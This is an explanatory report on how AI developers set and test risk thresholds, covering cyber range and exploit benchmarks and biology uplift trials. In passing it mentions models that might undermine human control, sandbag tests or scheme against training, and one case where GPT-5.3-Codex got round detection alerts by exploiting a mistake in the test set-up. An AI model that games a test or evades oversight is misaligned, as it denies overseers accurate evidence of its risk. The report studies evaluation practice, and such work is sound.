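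A buffer for growth between assessments may be too small to cover measurement error. Suppose a score of 50% corresponds to the critical level, models usually gain 4 points between assessments, and the company sets the alert at 45%. A model that scores 40% triggers no alert, even if an attacker with better tools could raise its score to 55%, which is over the critical level. Google DeepMind tries to reduce this kind of error by testing models with suitable tools and computing budgets, but it does not say how large the buffer is or how much error the buffer should cover.

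When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consulting internal and external experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may instead include "updating the alert threshold".

Allowing this is reasonable if the alert came from a test that turned out to be irrelevant, because keeping the old threshold would produce a false alarm for every later model. But a company could also use the provision to explain away every alert. With the invented model, test A would set off the alert, and the company could cite the low score on test B as a reason to reset the threshold. It could then rely on the lower score, but only after someone had looked into the disagreement.

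If an assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the critical levels, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable because the model "should not possess" the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The framework requires a safety case only for models that have reached such a level. A developer relying on an inability argument therefore has to document less than one relying on safeguards, even though inability is harder to show by testing.

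The April 2026 version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One of these reverses the burden of proof, because a model reaches it when it has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind then has to assess the remaining risk periodically, including from its own internal use of the model.

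Google DeepMind also argues in the framework that some tests need to be more cautious than others. Attackers may work much harder than testers to get dangerous help from a model, so tests for misuse should lean towards overestimating that help. But the company doesn't expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience of using a model is good evidence of how much the model can speed up research.

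However, that evidence comes late. Google DeepMind's threshold for research acceleration applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress already well above historical rates. Any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic began with the most specific rules of the three companies and gradually replaced them with broader arguments. Under its first policy, in 2023, it specified tests in advance, set aside 1% of compute for eliciting a model's abilities and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give a warning well before further scaling took a model over a threshold.

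The buffer proved hard to measure. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin the policy had promised, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

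In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer and the tests specified in advance from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and required stronger safeguards otherwise. It did not specify how far was sufficient.

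In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to write an affirmative case about the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway.

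This is a good way to handle a borderline model when the extra safeguard takes little effort. If failing to notice a crossed threshold were 99 times as bad as writing an unnecessary report, the decision rule would put the cut-off at a 1% probability that the model had crossed it. The company should then write the report even if it thought the model was probably below the threshold. The same threshold can need different cut-offs for different responses. A 1% probability would not justify a long pause in development, because an unnecessary pause would do far more harm than an unnecessary report.

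Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, discussing whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds and whether the models' benefits justify the risks. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will determine whether a model is over a threshold.

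The newer thresholds can also be crossed on weaker evidence of danger. One applies to AI systems with enough access and ability to make it "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely. Another is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, so a forecast can be enough. Anthropic revised that threshold in July 2026 and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

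These changes made some thresholds easier to cross, but crossing them now commits Anthropic to less. The strongest safeguards are in a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be true, but it has little to do with measurement, because a company could be quite sure that a model was dangerous and still reach the same conclusion.

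Anthropic's decision process is more detailed than Google DeepMind's. Staff draft the risk report and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report and the criticism. Both must approve any decision to proceed that depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

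Outside reviewers have a more limited role. Anthropic must bring one in when the trust asks for a review, or when a report covers a model over the AI research threshold and is redacted so heavily that the public cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version of the report and, in a required external review, publishes any disagreements, but has no veto. With the invented model, the reviewer could at least point out that Anthropic had relied on test B and explain why test A was better.

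### How sure a company has to be

The companies use different phrases for the evidence that triggers a response. OpenAI acts when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it acted on Astra when it could not rule this out. For most of its levels, Google DeepMind waits until an assessment indicates that a model has reached them. Anthropic's phrases include "plausible" and "observe or expect".

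These phrases can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. In the earlier example, experts thought there was a 30% chance that the invented model was over the threshold. Nobody could rule that out, and most people would call it plausible, but few would expect it. None of the companies attaches a probability to its wording, so two careful reviewers could agree on the 30% and still disagree about whether the framework had been triggered.

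A related criticism is that the frameworks imply more confidence than the tests allow. They classify each model as above or below a threshold, with different obligations in each case, but the evidence often supports only a broad range of estimates. Barnett and Thiergart's objection that tests cannot establish an upper bound applies here. OpenAI comes close to conceding this by calling its results lower bounds, yet low scores can still lead to a finding that the model is below the threshold and needs no further action.

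The problem also affects claims about safeguards, which are deployment claims. OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, approves of the proposed safeguards against misuse but objects that "it's very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but the framework sets no minimum refusal rate.

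The companies have reasonable arguments for leaving room for judgement. When Anthropic abandoned tests specified in advance, it said they might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It had also found that testing every three months pushed staff to run tests frequently rather than improve them. Google DeepMind says the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

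Experience supports the companies on the choice of tests, because someone has to be able to discard a bad one. A company that had committed in 2024 to the original set-up of CyberSecEval 2 would have badly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo's capabilities. A fixed rule can also lead a company to overestimate a model that scores well because it has seen the answers.

Companies can still decide in advance how sure they need to be. Judging which test better resembles a real attack requires technical knowledge that they may not have until they see the results. But how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm depends mainly on the harm at stake and the cost of the safeguards, and a company can estimate both before it tests the model. For instance, it could commit to applying its stronger safeguards whenever its reviewers put the chance that the model has crossed a threshold above 10%, and then publish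 their estimates alongside the scores. The reviewers could still get the probability wrong, but the company could not quietly raise the cut-off because a release date was near.

Under such a rule, the company would still be judging its own model. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it recommends that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this in the shorter term under voluntary arrangements.

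## Cyber attack tests on challenges, simulated networks and real software

To argue that a model falls below a cyber threshold, a developer has to turn a general worry about hacking into specific tasks that the model can pass or fail. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps for this kind of argument, called an inability argument.

They start by dividing attacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline if necessary.

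For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. Attackers range from beginners to well-funded states, so the full list would be very long. At a minimum, the developer tests the combinations that need the least sophisticated abilities, reasoning that a model that can't help with the easiest harmful task is unlikely to help with harder ones.

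This assumes that models and people find the same things difficult, which is only roughly true. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to write the template, notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. A model might fail the "easiest" task for an incidental reason and still be useful for a harder one, so testing a few harder tasks is worthwhile too.

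The next step is to choose proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of hacking puzzles, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them, with pass marks matched to levels of human skill. The developer has to show that the model wouldn't raise the non-expert to the next level, that of a cybersecurity apprentice. It also has to justify the puzzles and pass marks, either by asking experts or by having people of each skill level attempt the tasks. Finally, it has to show that its testers elicited the model's abilities properly.

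The developer's choice of puzzles determines the task distribution used in the argument. Goemans and colleagues list two objections to this step. Commercial pressure could lead testers to pick tasks that the model does badly on, and a combined score may not reflect everything the model can do in practice. They suggest having outsiders validate the choice. They also recommend conservative thresholds, to allow for attackers with better tools or data than the testers.

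*Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, AISI's summary of the work, adds that confidence in the whole argument should fall as scores approach a threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the puzzles represent real attacks, whether the pass mark is right and whether the model is sandbagging. AISI expects developers of more capable models to need arguments about safeguards too.

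### Putting a probability on the argument

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how confident a developer could be in such a case. They applied Assurance 2.0, a general method for building and checking safety cases, to the part of the template that deals with novel attacks. In that part, the developer claims that it would detect such an attack within one day, revise the safety case within another five and take the model offline within one more, seven days at most in total.

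Barrett and colleagues gave these three claims illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and also allowed for doubts about four assumptions that connect the evidence to the conclusion. Adding up the doubts gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7 for the three claims, and the assumptions take the total above 1, so this method can't guarantee any confidence in the conclusion. Multiplying all the probabilities, as if the claims and assumptions were independent, gives 0.2.

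They then asked how sure the developer would have to be of each of the seven parts to be 95% sure of the conclusion:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

A developer would struggle to be 99.3% sure that its own executives would withdraw a profitable model within a day, and this is only a fragment of the full safety case. The cost ratio in the decision rule changes the target. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer needs 90% confidence, or about 98.5% for each part. If a miss is 100 times as bad, each part needs almost 99.9%. (This treats the model as dangerous whenever the argument fails, which is harsher than necessary.)

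Barrett and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the arithmetic, which is that adding any uncertain step lowers the result. A developer that spells out its reasoning in detail therefore ends up with less confidence than one that skips the difficulties. The steps also aren't independent, because the same team and budget may be behind all three.

Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely the objections to the template were to hold, using a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, playing expert roles such as economist and futurist. The panel's estimates were 66% for the chance that testers under pressure would bias the choice of tasks and 19% for the chance that models would scheme to get round further training. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but this is expected from copies of one model and doesn't make the answers accurate. The panel had earlier done well on 100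 forecasting questions with known outcomes, but there is no comparable record of outcomes for safety cases. The exercise is more useful for deciding which objections to investigate first than for supplying the probability in the decision rule.

### What each kind of test leaves out

Cyber tests come in three main kinds. The puzzles in the template are capture-the-flag challenges, in which testers hide a string of characters, called a flag, in a computer system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. These challenges are easy to mark automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report on safety tests that accompanied the model, points out that they cover only isolated skills and attack paths laid out in advance. A real attacker has to plan a campaign and adapt when it goes wrong.

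Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can link many steps together. "The Last Ones", a range built by AISI, has 32 steps, from exploring a company network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI warns in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that its ranges have no active defenders, lack common defensive tools and don't penalize a model for actions that would set off security alerts. OpenAI says its own ranges have fewer of the old files and settings that build up in a real network over years of use and could distract an intruder.

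The remaining tests use real software with real flaws but vary in how much help they give the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a way to use it. An attacker needs to do both. In CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past flaws, the model gets a description of each flaw and must make the program crash. ExploitGym also provides a description of the flaw, and switches off standard protections. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. A model's training data may also have included information about old flaws.

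### The results side by side

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (announced in April 2026) both took all three kinds of test. Anthropic's scores on real software come from two summaries, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* and *Firefox 147*.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| **Capture-the-flag challenges** | Level with its predecessor on professional-level challenges (16 runs each, scored on success within 12 attempts) | 73% on AISI's expert-level challenges (5 runs each, up to 50 million tokens) |
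| **Simulated networks** | 12 of OpenAI's 15 scenarios, or 80% (a pass means at least one success in 16 attempts) | "The Last Ones" completed in 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 of 32 steps (up to 100 million tokens) |
| **Real software** | 90% on CVE-Bench, a test on flawed web applications (3 runs on each of 34 tasks) | 83% on CyberGym and 84% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser |
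| **Harder test with no success** | CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks (up to 1,000 turns per challenge) | "Cooling Tower", AISI's range with industrial control systems (up to 100 million tokens) |

The two columns don't show which model is better, because the testers used different tasks, budgets and scoring rules. The scoring rules alone make a large difference. Mythos Preview's ten attempts at "The Last Ones" score 30% if testers count completed attacks, 69% if they count steps, and a pass under OpenAI's rule of one success in 16 attempts.

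OpenAI's rule suits an attacker who can try again without consequences. A model that succeeds in a scenario 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If defenders would notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, 10% is a better estimate. The choice of scoring rule therefore depends partly on a guess about how defenders would respond, even when the test doesn't include any.

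### Why OpenAI began treating models as High

OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, and then GPT-5.2-Codex below its High threshold for cybersecurity, while expecting models to cross it soon. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model it treated as High. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the model "hits 'high'", but according to the model's system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it was over the threshold and could not rule it out. A month later, OpenAI extended the safeguards for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

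The decision on GPT-5.3-Codex rested on three tests: the professional capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench and the simulated networks. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that all of them required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It matched one test to each of these skills and set a warning score for each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three scores. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for High capability, so it claimed only that it couldn't rule High out.

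The improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex was uneven. Performance on the capture-the-flag challenges didn't change. The score on CVE-Bench, OpenAI's measure of consistency, rose from 87% to 90%, or about three runs out of 102. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, but if the warning score lay between 87% and 90%, chance could have put the two models on different sides of it. The simulated networks are better evidence of a real change, because the number of scenarios passed rose from 8 to 12 out of 15.

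Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, got a lower result, with the model solving none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench. OpenAI published this result but still treated the model as High, which follows the usual rule for risk claims. OpenAI added monitoring and required frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity, but most logged-in users kept their access. A false alarm would therefore have done limited harm, so even a modest probability that the model was over the threshold justified treating it as High.

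OpenAI had been less cautious with its earlier models. A model had to reach all three warning scores, so one low result could keep it below High, however well it did on the other tests. This rule makes sense if an attack needs all three skills and the model has to supply them all. But a human attacker may already be good at planning and running an operation and need help only with exploits, in which case a low score on a simulated network is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's definition of High covers this case, since a model can qualify by automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws without automating whole operations.

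### Why real software mattered more for Mythos and Astra

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organizations used the model to secure their software. Results on capture-the-flag challenges gave little reason for the restriction, because other models scored about as well. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 100% on Cybench, a well-known set of these challenges. UC Today reports that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

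Mythos Preview scored 84% on the Firefox test and Opus 4.6 scored 15.2%, although a developer relying on Cybench would have judged the two models equally capable. *Firefox 147* calls the gap in Firefox scores a key data point behind the restricted release.

By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench because they were saturated. It relied instead on tests against real software for its finding on Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of why the company distrusted the model's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory.

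Part of the score may therefore have come from memory. Exploiting remembered flaws is still dangerous for anyone who hasn't updated their software, but the Critical threshold concerns undiscovered flaws. On the replacement test of newer flaws, however, the model also found and exploited two previously unknown ones, which memory can't explain.

### Low results that didn't last

Some scores were low because testers set a small token budget. AISI allows models only 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of cyber tasks to keep results comparable over time, and says this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens. A safety case that relied on the capped scores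 would have understated the risk from anyone able to pay for more tokens.

Another low result came from an outdated version of the model. AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved during development), which never completed "Cooling Tower". These early results led some people to conclude that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. According to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing's members received the newer checkpoint, so the first published scores were for a different version from theirs. A safety case has to state which version of a model it covers.

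The early failure on "Cooling Tower" was also poor evidence of inability because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. AISI built the range to test attacks on industrial control systems, and the failure didn't measure the model's ability to carry those out. Small samples add to the uncertainty. Even if a model fails all of ten independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 26%.

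GPT-5.3-Codex scored zero on CyScenarioBench, but Mythos Preview later scored 29.2%, and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, scored 36.7% in June 2026. The later scores don't show that the zero was wrong for GPT-5.3-Codex, but they do show how quickly a developer has to redo an inability argument for its next model. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier had been 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Even on the 4.7-month trend, a developer whose model could complete tasks half as long as the dangerous ones would expect a new model to reach the dangerous length in less than five months.

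### High results without defenders

The simulated networks give the best reason to think the high scores overstated the danger, because a model can complete them even if it would set off every alarm in a real company. One of OpenAI's scenarios did include detection rules, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it. The model at first got round the alerts by exploiting a mistake in the test set-up, but couldn't once OpenAI had fixed it. Irregular's results also suggest that the high scores overstated the danger. The model succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks, but only 53% on challenges about evading detection and defences. The two sets of tests used different challenges, so the 33-point gap doesn't measure the effect of adding defenders to a network.

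Results from finding flaws in real software are also hard to interpret. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But several AI tools had already searched curl's code, so there may have been little left to find. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Epoch AI cautions that much of this increase could come from spending, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget is less clear.

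Nobody has yet published a measurement of how much active defenders would lower these scores, although AISI is building ranges that include them. Until someone does, a developer that lowers a high score because the test had no defences is guessing how much to lower it. That guess could be wrong, as Astra shows, because it succeeded against the well-protected browser and operating system in the expert-led assessments as well as on benchmarks that could have been dismissed as artificial. Those assessments tested technical protections rather than staff watching for intruders, so they did not measure the effect of active defenders.

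For some attacks, a range without defenders is a fair test, and its results need no discount. AISI concluded from the early results on "The Last Ones" that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. Many real organizations have networks like this, and a developer whose safety case concerns attacks on them should use the higher estimate. The same score is much weaker evidence of what the model could do to a bank or a power grid with a security team on duty, so a safety case about those targets needs a test that includes a security team.

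## Biology tests on paper and in the laboratory

Cyber testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, but biology testers have to rely on proxy tasks. They test what a model knows or have people try harmless laboratory work with its help.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that the Forum's members' biology thresholds all centre on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise, compared with the other resources they could use. This extra help is called uplift, and an uplift trial measures it by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. As of 2025, OpenAI's baseline was the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's was the online resources of 2023. The control group in an uplift trial therefore usually gets the internet with AI tools blocked.

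The forum acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed meaning, so a company could measure uplift perfectly and still not know whether its model was over the threshold.

### From exam questions to laboratory work

The cheapest tests are knowledge questions. A high score shows that a model can state the facts correctly, but it is weak evidence of uplift because many of those facts are in textbooks.

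Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask why. They come closer to measuring the danger, because a beginner would normally need an experienced colleague for this kind of help. But the expert who wrote the question has already noticed the relevant details and described them in the right terms. A beginner looking at a failed experiment may not know which details to mention.

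In a planning task, the model designs a whole procedure. Graders usually judge the plan by reading it, so they can miss a mistake that would ruin the work. Someone would still have to carry out the plan by hand, with suitable equipment and materials, and the forum warns that information alone may not be enough for that.

A high score on an early step can therefore overstate the danger. The score can also understate the danger, because most benchmarks give the model one attempt at each question, but a real user could ask follow-up questions for weeks and check one model's answers against another's.

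### Novices at a computer

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of difficult troubleshooting questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the test designers' finding that the best reasoning model they tested outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities.

The average expert scored only 22.2%, partly because the scoring is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the expert has to pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. In their own laboratories they could take longer and ask for help, so the comparison probably understates their ability at work.

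Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use the models' knowledge. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each, with or without models. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

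The novices averaged 5.1% on the VCT without models and 27.7% with them, which also beat the experts. With models, they beat the expert average on three of the four tests that had one. Across all eight sets of tasks, models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4.

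The novices often did worse with a model's help than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%. A novice who had copied the model's answers would have done better, so uplift could rise as people learn to use models, even if the models stay the same.

Access to models did not improve scores on one planning task. The researchers gave both groups the published paper that the task was based on, and the group with models scored 53.4%, while the internet group scored 58.2%. This suggests that much of the models' value came from finding the right information. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants and some models refused to help.

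### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of novices doing physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

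The participants attempted five tasks that represent the skills needed to make a virus, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The AI models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off.

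The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models succeeded, as did five without them.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Setting** | Computer | Laboratory |
| **Participants** | 57 | 153 |
| **Success without models** | About 5% | 6.6% |
| **Success with models** | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| **Effect of models** | Odds of success 4.16 times as high | Success rate 0.79 times as high |
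| **95% interval for the effect** | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Other laboratory results favoured the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and generally got further through the procedures.

Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, because it uses far more data than nine successes. But they chose the analysis after the trial, so the estimate deserves less confidence than one from a planned analysis.

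### Why the two results can both be right

The two intervals barely overlap when put on the same scale, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A common but incomplete explanation is that the hard part of biology is manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply.

Suppose that success requires both a correct plan and manual skill. If 20% of novices find a correct plan without a model and 80% with one, and 8% of either group has the manual skill, then 1.6% succeed without a model and 6.4% with one. The model still makes success four times as likely. Difficult manual work doesn't reduce the relative gain, but it makes the gain harder to detect because few people in either group succeed.

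The relative gain shrinks if the internet group catches up on planning. Given eight weeks, perhaps 80% of that group would find a correct plan, compared with 95% of the model group. Success rates would then be 6.4% and 7.6%, or about five and six people in groups of 77. On a test lasting minutes or hours, the model group could score several times higher, because the internet group wouldn't have time to find the answers.

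The cell culture results fit this explanation. More than half of the internet group succeeded, and the people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. If the benefit of a model is the time it saves, its importance depends on the attacker, since six days may matter little to someone who has a year and no fear of discovery.

The models also often suggested the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA assembly task. People with models asked for materials sooner, but because of these errors they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A novice may be unable to spot errors like these that an expert would catch.

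Some participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have shown the model what was going wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But people who used the models more were not detectably more successful at cell culture, so poor use is probably not the whole explanation.

### What the laboratory trial leaves open

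The laboratory trial found no significant uplift, which a developer could cite as evidence that mid-2025 models were below the threshold, but the interval for the main result is too wide to establish that the risk was low. It runs from a 76% reduction in success to more than two and a half times as much success.

The trial was too small because its designers expected the work to be easier. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

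Suppose a reviewer initially thought it equally likely that the models double the odds of success or have no effect. The trial would miss a doubling 64% of the time and, with a false positive rate of 5%, would correctly find no significant effect 95% of the time if there was none. Knowing only that the result was not statistically significant, the reviewer should still put the chance of a doubling at 0.64/(0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. The details of the result would lower this somewhat. But if a doubling counted as significant help and a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, that chance would have to fall below 10% before the reviewer accepted the risk claim.

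The trial is more informative about very large effects. The pooled estimate suggests that an uplift of more than 2.6 times is unlikely for people and models like those in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this figure as a worst case, because newer models, better tools and more skilled users could all increase the uplift. But participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, and any of these could stop a real attacker.

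In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn by working alongside experts. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One case can't show how often beginners would succeed, but the trial offers some support for the argument. Its designers had expected cell culture to be difficult because they thought it depended on tacit knowledge, but most of the novices managed it.

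### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Developers had to make decisions before this evidence existed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which its policy called the AI Safety Level 3 standard. It explained in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether the model needed them but could no longer rule it out.

Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's uplift trials showed notable uplift on planning how to acquire a bioweapon, and that this contributed to the decision. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. A trial that small can't prove that a model is over the threshold, but a positive result is a good reason not to declare the model safe.

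OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice create a known biological threat.

OpenAI had not done this for o3, an earlier model. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, pointed out that OpenAI considered one biology test nearly saturated by o3, and that o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on three others. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of the High threshold, but it didn't explain why these scores put o3 below the threshold or what score would have put it above.

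Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in other companies' reports. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently get users through the key bottlenecks, but published results from only six multiple-choice tests, with no human comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, was below its threshold, but mostly didn't explain which tests it had based that conclusion on.

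In the discussion of this criticism, one commenter defended high thresholds. The tests didn't require a model to remember earlier work or learn from experience, and the commenter thought these abilities accounted for much of the gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness. The laboratory trial, in which participants could use o3, later gave this defence some support. OpenAI may have been right about o3, but the criticism still applies. OpenAI could have published an argument that good answers would not lead to laboratory success, and reviewers could then have asked for its evidence.

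### The threshold for novel weapons

By 2026, Anthropic's main dispute was about CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The lower threshold, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons.

Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's findings from April 2026. The model could save even experts substantial time. In one uplift trial, however, no plan was both much improved by the model and credible enough to carry out.

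Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its August 2026 risk report. It found that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but don't meet CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" such attackers, and now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to find significant uplift and still place the models below CB-2, so the lower classification depends on the new definition as well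 as the tests.

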